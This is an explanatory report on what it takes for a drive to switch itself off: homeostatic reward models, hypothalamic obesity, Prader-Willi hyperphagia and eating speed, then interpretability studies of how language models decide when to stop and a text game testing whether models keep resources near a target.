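Body weight may be able to settle without a stored target, but a meal usually ends with food still available, so eating itself has to reduce the drive to eat. The same applies to thirst and salt appetite. Any such drive needs at least seven things to turn itself off, and each of them is missing or works badly in some animals or people.

### Reward as a fall in drive

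Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, give hunger and reward a mathematical form. They describe the body's state as a set of variables, such as glucose and temperature, each with a set point. If *hᵢ* is the present value of a variable and *hᵢ*\* is its set point, then

drive = (Σ |*hᵢ*\* − *hᵢ*|ⁿ)^(1/*m*)

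where *n* and *m* control how steeply the drive rises as the body moves away from its set points. The reward from eating something is the amount by which it lowers the drive. With a single variable *h*, a set point of 100, *n* = 2 and *m* = 1, the formula becomes

drive = (100 − *h*)²

Suppose an animal starts at *h* = 60 and eats three portions that each raise *h* by 20. The table compares each portion's reward with its logarithmic value, ln(*h* after / *h* before), a measure economists often use for goods such as money.

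| Portion | Change in *h* | Change in drive | Reward | Logarithmic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60 to 80 | 1,600 to 400 | 1,200 | 0.29 |
| Second | 80 to 100 | 400 to 0 | 400 | 0.22 |
| Third | 100 to 120 | 0 to 400 | −400 | 0.18 |

Under the drive formula, the animal should refuse the third portion even if it takes no effort to get. On the logarithmic scale, each portion is worth less than the last but always more than zero. Even a portion that takes *h* from 1,000 to 1,020 is worth 0.02, so the animal should never refuse food that takes no effort to get.

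*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) confirms that food has a negative reward once the animal is at or past its set point. Real animals only partly fit this. Edmund Rolls's monkeys refused glucose when they were full of it, but Berridge's rats liked sweet tastes less after a meal without showing more disgust. An ordinary meal may bring the reward of food close to zero without making it negative.

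The three rewards in the table add up to 1,200, the same as the first portion earns alone, because 80 and 120 are equally far from the set point. If an animal gives equal weight to rewards at all times, its total depends only on where it starts and finishes, so it could nearly starve along the way without reducing its total. Keramati and Gutkin show that discounting later rewards avoids this problem. If each step of waiting takes 10 percent off a reward, eating two portions straight away is worth 1,200 + 0.9 × 400 = 1,560, while waiting one step first reduces this to 1,404. They prove that, with discounting, the behaviour that earns the most reward also keeps the body closest to its set points, when sooner deviations count more heavily.

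This is a theory of how an animal should behave, and nobody has found the drive function in the brain. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies the formula to salt appetite and notes that the recorded brain activity might represent the body's state itself rather than the drive.

### A variable that eating changes, and a sensor for it

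For a drive to turn itself off, eating must first change something inside the animal. Sham feeding barely does this, and the animal keeps eating. The change doesn't have to be in what the animal ultimately needs. For example, the animal needs energy, but stomach stretch is a useful signal because it normally rises closely enough with energy intake.

The brain also needs a way to detect the change. Ob/ob mice lack leptin, and db/db mice lack a working receptor for it. Both overeat, so behaviour alone can't show whether the hormone or the receptor is the problem.

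### A level that counts as enough

A fullness signal can end a meal only if something sets the level at which eating stops. The relative strength of the brain connections that promote and inhibit eating could set this level without the brain having to store it as a number. In a toilet cistern, the length and angle of the float's arm set the water level in a similar way.

Damage to the hypothalamus seems to change this level. Researchers first suspected the pituitary gland, just below the hypothalamus, because injecting chromic acid into it made rats obese. But Hetherington and Ranson point out in *Experimental Hypothalamico-Hypophyseal Obesity in the Rat* that removing the pituitary did not make rats obese, so the acid had probably damaged the hypothalamus above. In *Hypothalamic lesions and adiposity in the rat* (1940), they tested this by destroying small areas of the hypothalamus in young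 and adult rats, using a frame that holds the head still and guides an electrode to a chosen point in the brain. Rats with damage in and around the ventromedial hypothalamus became extremely fat.

John Brobeck repeated the operation while he was a medical student at Yale. According to the Society for the Study of Ingestive Behavior's *Ingestive Classics*, he wanted to show he could place lesions accurately before operating on his supervisor's diabetic animals, and he found that his own rats were getting fat. By 1951, Anand and Brobeck reported in *Localization of a “Feeding Center” in the Hypothalamus of the Rat* that the obesity came mainly from a large increase in eating. The result is easy to reproduce. In *Setmelanotide-mediated MC4R activation improves hypothalamic obesity via CaMKK2/AMPK pathways*, four weeks after surgery, rats with damage to the ventromedial and arcuate areas weighed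 27 percent more than rats that had a mock operation.

Researchers named the ventromedial hypothalamus the "satiety center". According to *Epigenetic Mechanisms of Obesity*, the name may not be appropriate, since many other areas also signal satiety. In 1973 Richard Gold argued that the obesity seen after ventromedial lesions came from damage to nearby nerve fibres rather than to the ventromedial nucleus itself.

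The rats had not completely lost the ability to stop eating. They gained weight quickly for some weeks and then levelled off. In 1966 Bartley Hoebel and Philip Teitelbaum fattened rats before the operation and found that the already obese rats did not overeat afterwards. A rat with no upper limit would have kept gaining, so the lesion seems to have raised the limit.

Damage to a sensor could have the same effect. *Epigenetic Mechanisms of Obesity* reports that mice develop a similar condition if researchers remove the leptin receptor from one type of ventromedial cell. A brain that detects only part of the leptin signal would act as if the body had less fat than it does, and weight would settle higher. Researchers therefore can't tell from the final weight whether the target or the measurement has changed.

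People can develop the same problem after a tumour, surgery or injury damages the hypothalamus. *Appetite- and Weight-Regulating Neuroendocrine Circuitry in Hypothalamic Obesity* quotes a definition of the condition as "intractable weight gain after any hypothalamic damage". The hypothalamus is tiny and its parts lie close together, so in most patients nobody can tell which circuit has failed.

### A link from the signal to behaviour

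Prader–Willi syndrome shows how strong hunger can be even when the body has plenty of energy and still signals much of it. The syndrome affects about one in 20,000 newborns and occurs when certain genes on the father's copy of chromosome 15 are missing or inactive. Tauber, Diene and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperphagia in Prader–Willi syndrome*, describe how the syndrome develops. Babies feed poorly at first. Between about two and four and a half years of age, children gain excess weight without eating more, and their appetite increases only later. Hyperphagia, an extreme and persistent drive to eat, often begins in mid-childhood.

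People with Prader-Willi syndrome can feel full, but only after eating far too much, and the feeling soon fades. *Behavioral features in Prader-Willi syndrome (PWS)* reports that they can readily eat up to three times the normal number of calories at a meal.

In people with Prader–Willi syndrome, leptin generally rises with body fat, so the main signal about fat reserves seems intact. The gut's signals are less clear. Höybye and Petersson (2025), in *Neuropeptides and the Autonomic Nervous System in Prader–Willi Syndrome*, cite studies in which CCK did not rise after meals. Ghrelin is unusually high, but it is already high before the hyperphagia begins, and drugs that lower it do not reduce appetite, according to *Endocrine manifestations and management of Prader-Willi syndrome*.

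Brain scans suggest that much of the problem lies in how the brain responds to food and fullness. Parts of the cortex that normally respond to fullness do so only weakly, while areas involved in reward respond strongly to food. People with a smaller hypothalamus also tend to have worse hyperphagia. Tauber and colleagues conclude that several systems fail together, and they caution that the strong reward response might be a normal result of constant hunger. Although the syndrome therefore involves more than one fault, it does show that a body can produce a normal signal about its reserves without that signal reducing the drive to eat.

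Because the brain does not switch off the drive to eat, carers have to restrict eating by locking kitchens, limiting access to money and serving measured meals on a fixed timetable. Tauber and colleagues call this an "externalised satiety system". It can prevent obesity, but *Efficacy and safety of semaglutide for obesity and hyperphagia in adults* notes that it leaves the drive itself in place. Someone in a well-run home may rarely search for food and still think about it all day.

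In March 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first drug for this hunger, a slow-release form of diazoxide choline. The European Medicines Agency's *Withdrawal of application for the marketing authorisation of Viokat (diazoxide choline)* (2026) explains that the drug opens potassium channels in the hypothalamic cells that make AgRP and neuropeptide Y. This should lower both messengers and so reduce hunger.

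The evidence that diazoxide choline works is mixed. The first main trial compared it with a placebo in 127 people for 13 weeks and missed its main goal. In the second, *Diazoxide Choline Extended-release Tablets in Prader-Willi Syndrome*, 77 people who had already taken the drug for years either stayed on it or switched to a placebo. Over 16 weeks, their scores on a 36-point hyperphagia questionnaire worsened by 2.6 points on the drug and 7.6 on the placebo. The European Medicines Agency considered these participants too highly selected to show that the drug works in general. It gave a provisional negative opinion, and the company withdrew its European application in April 2026.

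By the end of July 2026, the FDA had received reports of seven deaths and more than 100 other serious adverse events in people taking the drug, according to PWSA USA's *VYKAT XR (diazoxide choline)* (2026), a statement by clinicians and patient groups. Most involved fluid retention, breathing or the heart. The reports can't establish the cause, because these problems are common in the syndrome and between 1 and 3 percent of people with it die each year. In *Balancing Benefit, Risk, and Access to VYKAT XR*, Miller argues that poor dosing or monitoring may have contributed, and describes large improvements among patients. Miller was an investigator in one of the drug's trials, though, and clinical impressions are weaker evidence than a placebo comparison.

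Other treatments are less advanced. ARD-101, a drug that makes the gut release satiation hormones, reached a phase 3 trial, but its developer paused the trial in February 2026 after finding heart-related effects in healthy volunteers. The FDA put the programme on hold in May, according to IPWSO (2026), the international patient organisation. GLP-1 drugs have not clearly reduced hyperphagia in the syndrome. Setmelanotide acts later in the satiation pathway, at the melanocortin receptor. RTTNews' *Rhythm Reports Positive Preliminary Phase 2 Data For Setmelanotide In Treating Prader-Willi* describes encouraging six-month results from the drug's maker. If larger trials confirm these results, they would support the idea that the fault lies between the body's signals and the brain's response.

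### An estimate that arrives before digestion

Suppose an animal is 40 units short of its set point and eats 2 units a minute. It needs to eat for 20 minutes. If the signal about its internal state arrives 15 minutes late, the animal eats for 35 minutes and takes in 70 units, which is 30 too many. The size of the error is

overshoot = eating rate × delay

An animal that eats 3 units of food a minute and stops 15 minutes late would overeat by 45 units. To stop on time, it has to estimate the food's effect from taste, swallowing and stomach stretch, before digestion finishes.

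The estimate also has to be accurate. If the animal stops eating when signals from its mouth suggest it has taken in 40 units of energy, but the food contains 50% more energy than its taste suggests, the animal takes in 60 units, 20 too many.

Keramati and Gutkin include such an estimate in their theory, but for a different purpose. They propose that an animal calculates reward from the effect it expects a food to have, based on the food's taste. They apply this to an experiment on thirsty birds that had learned to peck a green key for water. The researchers then switched off the green key and offered a yellow one. Birds that received water in the mouth from the yellow key pecked it more and more, then gradually stopped as they filled up. Birds that received the same water through a stomach tube never learned to peck the key. Other birds received part of the water by each route, and they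 stopped after the same total amount regardless of the split.

Taste therefore seems to have made the water rewarding, while the total amount determined when the birds stopped. But in the model, water restores the body's state immediately, so an early signal has no delay to make up for. In sham-drinking dogs, signals from the mouth and throat also halted drinking for a while.

Body temperature provides another example of an early estimate. Keramati and Gutkin describe animals that received alcohol, which lowers body temperature, after the same cue every day. Over eight days the fall in temperature gradually disappeared as the animals learned to warm up in advance. When the cue came without alcohol on the ninth day, their temperature rose above normal, which shows that an anticipatory signal can cause an error when its prediction is wrong.

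### Food that outpaces the feedback

Ultra-processed foods, such as packaged snacks, soft drinks and other industrially made ready meals, may weaken satiation by speeding up eating and making the early estimate less accurate. In 2019 Kevin Hall and colleagues published a trial in which 20 adults lived in a research hospital for four weeks. The participants spent two weeks on an ultra-processed diet and two on a minimally processed one, in random order, and ate as much as they liked. The meals offered on the two diets were matched for calories, sugar, fat, fibre and salt.

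People ate about 500 kilocalories more a day on the ultra-processed diet and gained 0.9 kilograms, whereas they lost 0.9 kilograms on the other diet. They rated the two diets as similarly pleasant, so a simple difference in taste is unlikely to explain the result. They ate the ultra-processed meals faster. The solid ultra-processed food also had more calories per gram, because the researchers had matched the fibre in the two diets partly by adding it to drinks. The trial could not show which of these differences mattered most.

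Later trials point to eating speed as one cause. In a Japanese trial from 2024, nine overweight men ate about 800 kilocalories more a day and chewed less during a week of ultra-processed food. Ciarán Forde's group at Wageningen University then compared two diets with different textures. Both were ultra-processed, so processing can't explain why people ate about 370 kilocalories a day less when the texture slowed them down.

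These effects do not make weight gain inevitable. In a British trial published in 2025, 55 adults spent eight weeks on each of two diets that followed national healthy-eating advice. They lost about 2 percent of their weight on minimally processed food and 1 percent on ultra-processed food. The overshoot equation also covers only one meal. People could in principle eat less at dinner to make up for a large lunch, but Hall's participants evidently did not fully compensate during their two weeks.

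### Hunger has to return, at the right time

A feeding drive that switched off permanently would kill the animal. Anand and Brobeck found that rats stopped eating after damage to the lateral hypothalamus, which lies on either side of the area whose destruction causes obesity. The rats starved with food in front of them. Such lesions also cut dopamine fibres that rats need to move and seek rewards, so the animals were probably not permanently full. Some rats recover if researchers keep them alive by tube feeding. Still, the behaviour shows what happens when a falling energy supply no longer restarts eating.

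Hunger can also return too soon. Suppose an animal uses 0.1 units of energy a minute, eats one-unit bites and both starts and stops eating at a single threshold of 100 units. It would need another bite every ten minutes. Separate thresholds for starting and stopping solve this. If the animal starts eating at 60 and stops at 100, it eats for about 21 minutes and then waits 400 minutes, or nearly seven hours, before the next meal. Engineers call this gap between thresholds hysteresis, and a household thermostat uses it to avoid constantly switching the boiler on and off.

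A delay can produce a similar pattern with only one threshold, because the animal overshoots it. An animal that overshoots by 30 units takes five hours to use them up. Zanutto and Staddon's model of rat feeding produces separate meals in roughly this way.

In people, remembering a recent meal seems to help prevent another one soon after. In 1998 Paul Rozin and colleagues offered lunch to two patients with severe amnesia, who could not remember events from a few minutes earlier. The patients ate a second lunch when it was offered 10 to 30 minutes after the first, and they usually began a third. Two people with brain damage but intact memory refused the second meal.

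The patients' stomachs were still full, so signals from the gut were not enough to stop them from eating again. Rozin's group concluded that people decide whether to eat partly by remembering whether they have just eaten. The brain damage may also have made it harder for the patients to notice fullness, since the affected areas do more than store memories. Accepting a lunch is also a social habit, and the patients might not have looked for food if nobody had offered it.

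In 2008 Suzanne Higgs and colleagues reported that amnesic patients who ate several meals in a row still lost their liking for the particular food they had eaten. This loss of liking, called sensory-specific satiety, therefore doesn't require a conscious memory of the meal, although work by Rogers and colleagues suggests that attention and memory can affect it.

### A signal that is hard to fake

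If an animal could turn off its hunger without getting any food, it might starve. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals seek saccharin because its sweetness makes them overestimate how well it will meet their needs. Their proof that seeking reward keeps the body stable does not hold when such estimates are biased.

The brain limits this kind of error by checking one signal against another. For example, AgRP neurons become active again when the expected calories do not reach the gut. A false signal would have to trigger several sensors at different stages to end hunger for long.

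A drive that checks the body's state can still turn off at the wrong time if something bypasses its sensors. Semaglutide activates GLP-1 receptors in the brain whether or not the person has eaten, and people eat less even while their fat reserves shrink. Doctors want this effect, but other signals, including the fall in leptin, eventually work against it.

In 1965 Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy gave hungry rats one hour a day with two levers, one for food and one for electrical stimulation of the brain's reward areas. Some rats pressed so much for the stimulation that they starved. The stimulation did not change stomach volume, blood glucose or any other variable that eating changes, so the rats got no bodily signal that they had had enough.

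### Three ways to stop without satiation

A dog that has emptied its bowl may stop eating only because the food has run out. Refilling the bowl shows whether the dog was full. Similarly, someone with Prader–Willi syndrome may appear satisfied in a house with locked cupboards and start eating again as soon as a cupboard is left open.

An animal may also stop eating because food has become too much work to get. Suppose a rat will press a lever up to five times for a pellet. The first pellet takes one press, and each one after that takes one more press than the last. The rat stops after five pellets. If the requirement drops back to one press, it starts again at once, although nothing in its stomach has changed. Tiredness can also stop an animal for a while, as it did Claude Bernard's sham-drinking dog.

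Another need can have the same effect as food becoming harder to get. If *n* = 4 and *m* = 2 in Keramati and Gutkin's formula, an animal that is 40 units short of food and not thirsty gets a reward of 1,200 from its first portion of 20 units. If it is also 40 units short of water, the same portion gives a reward of only about 610. The thirsty animal may leave the food to find water, even though it needs just as much energy.

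Diminishing returns are the easiest to mistake for satiation, because in both cases each portion is worth less than the one before. Suppose an animal values food on the logarithmic scale, and the effort of getting each portion offsets 0.2 of its value. The animal takes the first two portions, worth 0.29 and 0.22, and leaves the third, worth 0.18. An animal with a set point of 100 also stops after two. If getting food no longer takes effort, the first animal takes the third portion and every one after it, but the animal with the set point still refuses more.

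### Tests for satiation

The following tests could apply to any system that seeks something and then stops. No single test is enough, because fatigue, illness or a lack of supplies can produce part of the same pattern.

- Offer more at no cost once the system stops. If it takes more, it may have stopped only because the supply ran out or the price was too high.
- Change the internal variable directly, as researchers do when they put food into the stomach through a tube. The system should seek less even though it has done nothing to earn the change.
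- Let the system succeed without changing the variable, as in sham feeding. It should keep going for longer than usual.
- Offer something that meets a different need. A sated system should still want it, while a tired or damaged one may not.
- Go past the stopping point and measure what another unit is worth. It should be worth nothing or less than nothing, rather than just a little less than the last.
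- Use up the supply and wait. The drive should return, and it should be stronger after a greater loss.
- Give a false signal that the need has been met. The system may stop briefly, but should start again when its other sensors show that nothing has arrived.

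## Do language models carry an internal signal for when to stop?

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It usually stops on its own. Whether this resembles satiation depends on what happens inside the network as an answer nears its end.

### A token that means "stop"

At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. Software turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token. The answer ends when the software picks the end-of-sequence token. *The Illusion of Friendship* (2026) points out that the software selects this token in the same way as any other word. In the formal account in *Large Language Models* (2026), every position after that token holds only padding.

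If the software always picks the highest-scoring token, the model stops when

*m* = *z*(end) − max *z*(any other token)

rises above zero, where *z* is a token's score. *Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models* (2026) uses this margin to study small networks trained to copy a sequence a given number of times. Changing the number in the instruction changed when the network stopped, although the stored sequence was the same. Chatbots usually pick tokens partly at random, so the end token can also come up when its score is not the highest.

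Language models learn when to stop from training texts that finish with an end token, but they can learn it badly. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025) reviews research in which translation models stopped too early, while image-captioning models trained on long captions kept writing after they had covered everything. In another experiment, networks trained without an end token handled sequences up to ten times longer than any they were trained on. The researchers suggested that learning the end token had led the other networks to track sequence length.

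Later training with rewards can change when a model stops. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that records the lengths of a model's correct answers, takes the range from the 30th to the 70th percentile as a target, and gives less reward for answers outside it.

The model's weights are numbers set during training, and they do not change in ordinary use. Anything that tracks an answer's progress must therefore be in the text so far or in the activations, the numbers the model computes from that text.

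A language model can stop without tracking how much of its answer remains. If it had a 2 percent chance of producing the end token at every step, its answers would average 50 tokens, and the expected remaining length would be 50 tokens at every point before the end. Researchers have to look inside the network to find out whether it does more than this.

### Reading the remaining length

Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) tested in *How Much is Left?* whether a language model's activations contain an estimate of how much text is still to come. They used three models with 7 to 8 billion weights: Llama-3.1-8B, Olmo-3-7B and Mistral-7B. In two of their seven datasets, the model had to count up or down. The other five contained school maths, competition maths, multiple-choice questions, long reasoning problems and trivia.

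They used a linear probe, a simple weighted sum fitted to the activations. If *h* is the list of activations after a token, the probe's estimate of the remaining length is

*r* = *w* · *h* + *b*

The researchers adjust *w* and *b* until the estimates are as close as possible to the true remaining lengths, and leave the model unchanged. A weighted sum does little computation of its own, so an accurate estimate means the activations already contained the information in an accessible form.

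They compared this probe with two simpler predictors. One always predicts the dataset's median remaining length. The other uses a probe to estimate the total length from the prompt alone, then counts down by one at each token. The table shows some of the average errors, in tokens.

| Model and dataset | Median | Countdown | Probe at every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, school maths | 70 | 44 | 37 |
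| Olmo, school maths | 124 | 95 | 77 |
| Mistral, school maths | 92 | 83 | 67 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 172 | 123 | 124 |
| Olmo, multiple choice | 185 | 127 | 134 |

The probe beat the median in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. It beat the countdown by more than one token in 13, roughly tied in two and did worse in five. In most cases, then, the activations gain information about the remaining length as the model writes.

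Much of the information about an answer's length is available before the model writes the first word. On the five ordinary-language datasets, the probe's estimate from the prompt had between 0.57 and 0.88 times the error of guessing the median length. For Llama on school maths, the probe's error was 42 tokens, against 59 for the median. Some of this error is unavoidable because the same prompt produces answers of different lengths. When the researchers ran each prompt ten times, a typical answer was about 35 tokens from the median of the other nine. Estimates based only on the prompt's length and choice of words, without activations, achieved about half of the probe's improvement over the median.

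Probes trained on one ordinary-language dataset beat the median on a different dataset in 29 of 44 tests, compared with only 2 of 28 for probes trained on counting. The ordinary-language probes therefore seem to detect something more general than the typical length of one kind of answer, though they often fail on a different dataset.

A probe cannot show what a model's estimate of how close it is to stopping is based on. The probe could also be picking up only that the model has reached a phrase like "so the answer is", which usually comes near the end.

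### The jump at "Wait"

An estimate that follows the state of the work should rise when the model finds a mistake, whereas a countdown can only fall. Merzouk and colleagues looked at the word "Wait", which often begins a correction. They used a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, because the others rarely corrected themselves on school maths.

"Wait" occurred 55 times in 1,287 answers. On average, the probe's estimate rose by 72.8 tokens at these points and fell by 0.7 at control positions matched for their place in the answer and for the probe's accuracy on that answer. It rose at 95 percent of the "Wait" tokens and 48 percent of the controls.

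The probe may be responding only to the word "Wait". In training texts, "Wait" tends to come before a lot of further work, so a probe could learn to add about 70 tokens whenever the word appears. The matching did not rule this out. All 55 cases also came from answers on which the probe was less accurate than usual. In one example, the estimate jumped from 71 to 277 tokens when about 800 remained.

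Researchers could compare cases where "Wait" introduces a quick check with cases where it introduces a long recalculation. If the estimate reflects the work ahead, it should rise more at "Wait" in the long cases, before the model has written any of the correction.

### Making answers longer or shorter

Merzouk and colleagues also tested whether changing the activations changes the length of the answer. At every token they added a fixed amount of the probe's own weights to the activations in one layer of Llama:

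*h*(new) = *h* + α*w* / ‖*w*‖

A positive α pushes the activations towards a longer estimate and a negative α towards a shorter one. On 1,319 school maths problems, answers averaged 155 tokens at α = −8, 227 with no push and 283 at α = 8, with intermediate lengths at the values in between.

The effect depended on the layer and the strength of the push. The researchers chose layer 24 and this range after trying three layers. At layer 16, a push of only 4 made 67 percent of answers run to the 1,024-token limit, while at layer 8 the same push made answers shorter. The researchers did not measure whether the steered answers were still correct. They also did not try pushing in a random direction, so it is unclear whether the effect is specific to the probe's direction.

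Merzouk and colleagues accept that changing the model's behaviour by steering does not show that the model uses the estimate when nobody interferes. The same limit applies to experiments that stimulate brain cells with light. Testing whether the model normally uses the estimate would require removing the natural activity along that direction and seeing whether the model still stops at the usual point.

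They also excluded answers unfinished at 1,024 tokens, which removed up to 37.5 percent of the long reasoning problems for Llama. They tested only models trained to follow instructions, and none as large as the leading models of 2026.

### Reasoning that never ends

*Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection* (Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar, 2026) is about answers that do not end. The study used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model that writes out its working before it answers. A special token marks the end of the working.

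On 200 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, 56.5 percent of runs ended on their own, and 96.5 percent of those gave the right answer. The rest were still going at the limit of 10,000 tokens, and only 11.5 percent of them were right. A problem's position in the exam, which the researchers used as a measure of difficulty, explained less than a fifth of the variation in whether runs ended on their own.

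They then repeated the runs and trained probes to predict early which ones would end. They scored each probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random run that ends above a random run that does not, so guessing gives 0.5. After 50 tokens, the probe scored 0.615, compared with 0.541 for a predictor that used only the model's uncertainty about the next token and the repetition in its text.

This is a weak signal. The probe did better than the simpler predictor at eight of nine points between 50 and 300 tokens, but the difference across all nine was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.063). The researchers also replaced any AUC below 0.5 with 1 minus that value, which tends to lift even a useless probe above chance. The score did not improve as the runs went on, so the signal does not seem to build up when reasoning goes badly.

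The failure to stop may come partly from the software always picking the most likely token. DeepSeek advises against this because it can cause repetition. Oladri and colleagues note that other researchers have found similar loops under standard settings, but Oladri's team did not check this.

### Reaching the answer and carrying on

Other probes find signs of progress during reasoning. Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025), in *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, divided each piece of reasoning into ten equal parts and trained probes to identify which part the model was in. The best probe was right 35.9 percent of the time, against 10 percent for guessing, but only 21.2 percent on reasoning longer than 16,000 tokens. They caution that the probe may partly be detecting the token's position in the text.

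In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B's activations just before its final answer are easy to tell apart from those before earlier steps. Pushing the activations towards this "termination-related" state shortened the reasoning, and pushing them away lengthened it. Small pushes changed accuracy by about 1 percent, but strong ones made the model loop through the same steps.

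Being near the end is different from having done enough, and reasoning models often continue long after they reach the right answer. *DyCon* (2026) used another language model to find where the correct answer first appeared. The median was 33 percent of the way through the reasoning for one model and 43 percent for another. Some of the later steps may be useful checks, since the model has no answer key. But according to *Stop Spinning Wheels* (2025), the last stage of reasoning often adds unnecessary tokens and can become an infinite loop.

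Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* that reasoning models have a good internal stopping signal, but that the usual way of picking tokens hides it. They had a model develop several lines of reasoning at once and kept those with the highest average probability. On 100 maths problems, accuracy rose from 84 to 92 percent while the reasoning shrank from 3,126 to 2,213 tokens. In the lines they kept, the token that ends the reasoning ranked first among the candidates when it appeared.

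However, that ranking used the average probability of the whole line. The end token's own probability at that step could be fairly low, so an ordinary run would often not stop there. The experiment shows that the model gives high probability to some short, good solutions, but not that a single run contains an internal signal that the work is done.

*SyncThink* (2026) tracked the rank of the end-of-reasoning token within individual runs. The rank fell below 10,000th as the model began restating the problem, then rose to around 1,000th as the model found an approach. The rank therefore changes with the stage of the work long before the model stops.

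### Counting to the end of a line

The clearest internal stopping signal controls where a line of text ends, rather than a whole answer. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks when it continues text whose lines all have about the same maximum width.

Suppose a line holds 50 characters, 42 are used, and the next word needs 10. The word does not fit, so the model should start a new line. Gurnee and colleagues found activations that represent the number of characters since the last line break, and others that represent the usual line width. Parts of the network compare the two to estimate how much room is left, and later parts compare that room with the length of the likely next word.

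The researchers showed that the model uses these numbers. When they replaced the activations for the current count with those for a different count, the model changed its prediction of a line break. When they removed the count, predictions became much worse where a line break was due and hardly changed elsewhere.

This mechanism resembles the cistern described at the start of the report. An internal count rises as the model writes, and the network ends the line based on a comparison between the count and a limit. The count then restarts from zero. Unlike the cistern, the model takes its limit from the earlier lines and keeps writing after the break.

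### The tests for satiation

Some tests for satiation suit language models well. One is to change the internal variable directly, as a stomach tube does in an animal. Researchers can do this by pasting most of a finished answer into the model's text. Merzouk and colleagues note that the network computes the same activations whether it generated a text or only received it, so the model should stop as soon as it would if it had written the text itself. Steering changes the variable even more directly, and it altered output length in both Merzouk's and Sun's experiments.

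Removing Claude's character count resembles sham feeding, because the line still fills up but the network no longer tracks it, and the model predicts the line break less accurately. For whole answers, the nearest experiment is Merzouk's, which pushed the model towards a longer estimate and made answers about a fifth longer. A closer match to sham feeding would hold the estimate at its starting value while the model works through the problem.

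A false signal of fullness should wear off, as the early fall in AgRP activity does when no calories follow. The jump at "Wait" could be a similar correction, if it is more than a response to the word. Such a correction has to come before the end token, because the network then computes nothing more until new text arrives, whereas an animal's stomach and intestine keep sending signals after the meal.

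Freely offering an animal more food is harder to imitate with a language model. Software can insert "Wait" just as the model is about to answer, and the model then continues, but this is more like putting food in the animal's mouth than refilling its bowl. A new message is closer to refilling the bowl, and a chatbot normally answers it however much it has just written.

One test of satiation is to offer an animal something that meets a different need. A sated animal refuses the food it has eaten but may still drink. This test is uninformative for a chatbot. After solving a maths problem, it will write a poem, but it will usually solve the same problem again too, so it shows no sign of being sated with one task in particular.

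### Is more reasoning worth less?

Another test is to continue past the stopping point and measure the effect of one more unit of reasoning. More reasoning can fail to improve accuracy or even reduce it. Oladri and colleagues found that 256 tokens of reasoning gave at least 95 percent of full accuracy on two easier sets of maths problems. When Sun and colleagues always inserted "Wait" with a prompt to double-check, accuracy on school maths fell by 30.5 percentage points.

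These figures measure the value of the extra text to someone who wants a correct answer. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for a signal of value inside the network. They found a small set of activations, which they call value neurons, that predict the model's chance of eventually answering correctly. Others, which they call dopamine neurons, track sudden changes in that chance. Setting the top 1 percent of value neurons in one layer to zero cut accuracy on a maths test from 75 to 37 percent, while zeroing random neurons made little difference. Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, partly because the chosen neurons may overlap with ones that are unusually active for other reasons.

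When the chance of success is already 95 percent, more reasoning has diminishing returns because it can add at most 5 percentage points. Satiation would instead mean that a correct answer itself became worth less after the model had produced several. Xu's experiments did not test for this.

### Nothing runs out

The last test is to use up the supply and see whether the drive returns, as hunger does after a fast. A language model doesn't run between messages, so nothing is depleted in that time. Given the same text, it will answer a new question in the same way after a second or a year.

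A model can take in only a limited amount of text, and a long conversation uses up that room. The room shrinks as the model writes and does not recover with time, so this is more like a notebook filling up than a body running low on food. The character count does return to zero, but because the line break itself resets it, this is not a returning need either.

### How far the comparison goes

The comparison between these signals and satiation is strongest if satiation means only the process that ends a meal. That process does not require the animal to have used up its reserves, and its early signals are predictions. The model's estimate of the remaining length is also a prediction. It changes during the answer, and altering it changes when the model stops. The estimate comes from training rather than evolution, but that does not determine whether it works by feedback.

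The main argument against the comparison with satiation is that the remaining-length estimate predicts text the model has not yet written, whereas stomach stretch responds to food the animal has already eaten. No researcher has shown that the estimate tracks how far the answer has met the user's request. The same evidence would fit something like a runner's sense of the distance left in a race, which can affect when the runner stops but doesn't indicate that the runner has had enough running.

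## Do trained systems stop acquiring when they have enough?

Ending an answer is a weak test of satiation because a system can do so without having collected anything. A stronger test gives the system something to collect and sets a level above which collecting more does harm. Researchers have tried this with language models in a simple text game. Others have built artificial needs into small learning programs, or measured when working AI agents treat a job as done.

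### Eating potatoes by number

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, turned hunger into a game. At each step, the prompt gives a language model the level of a quantity in its simulated body, and the model replies with a number of potatoes to eat. Each potato raises the level by one. A random change between −5 and +3 follows, so without food the level falls by an average of one per step:

level(next) = level + potatoes eaten + random change

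The game reports three separate rewards:

- Eating earns one point per potato.
- If the level is more than 10 below its target, the model loses 10 points for every unit of shortfall.
- If the level is more than 10 above its target, the model loses 10 points for every unit of excess.

A level 15 above the target therefore carries a penalty of 150 points at every step until it comes back into range. Unlike the drive-reduction formula, this game always gives some reward for eating, but the penalties soon outweigh it.

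Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, in 10 runs of 100 steps each. Both models largely succeeded when they had one quantity to control, eating when its level was low and waiting when it was high. The few failures did not involve runaway eating.

### Two quantities at once

The next version had two quantities, each with its own food and a target of 100. Neither affected the other, so the models only had to play the same game twice. Some runs went well to the end, but in others the models played sensibly for a while and then drove one quantity far beyond its target.

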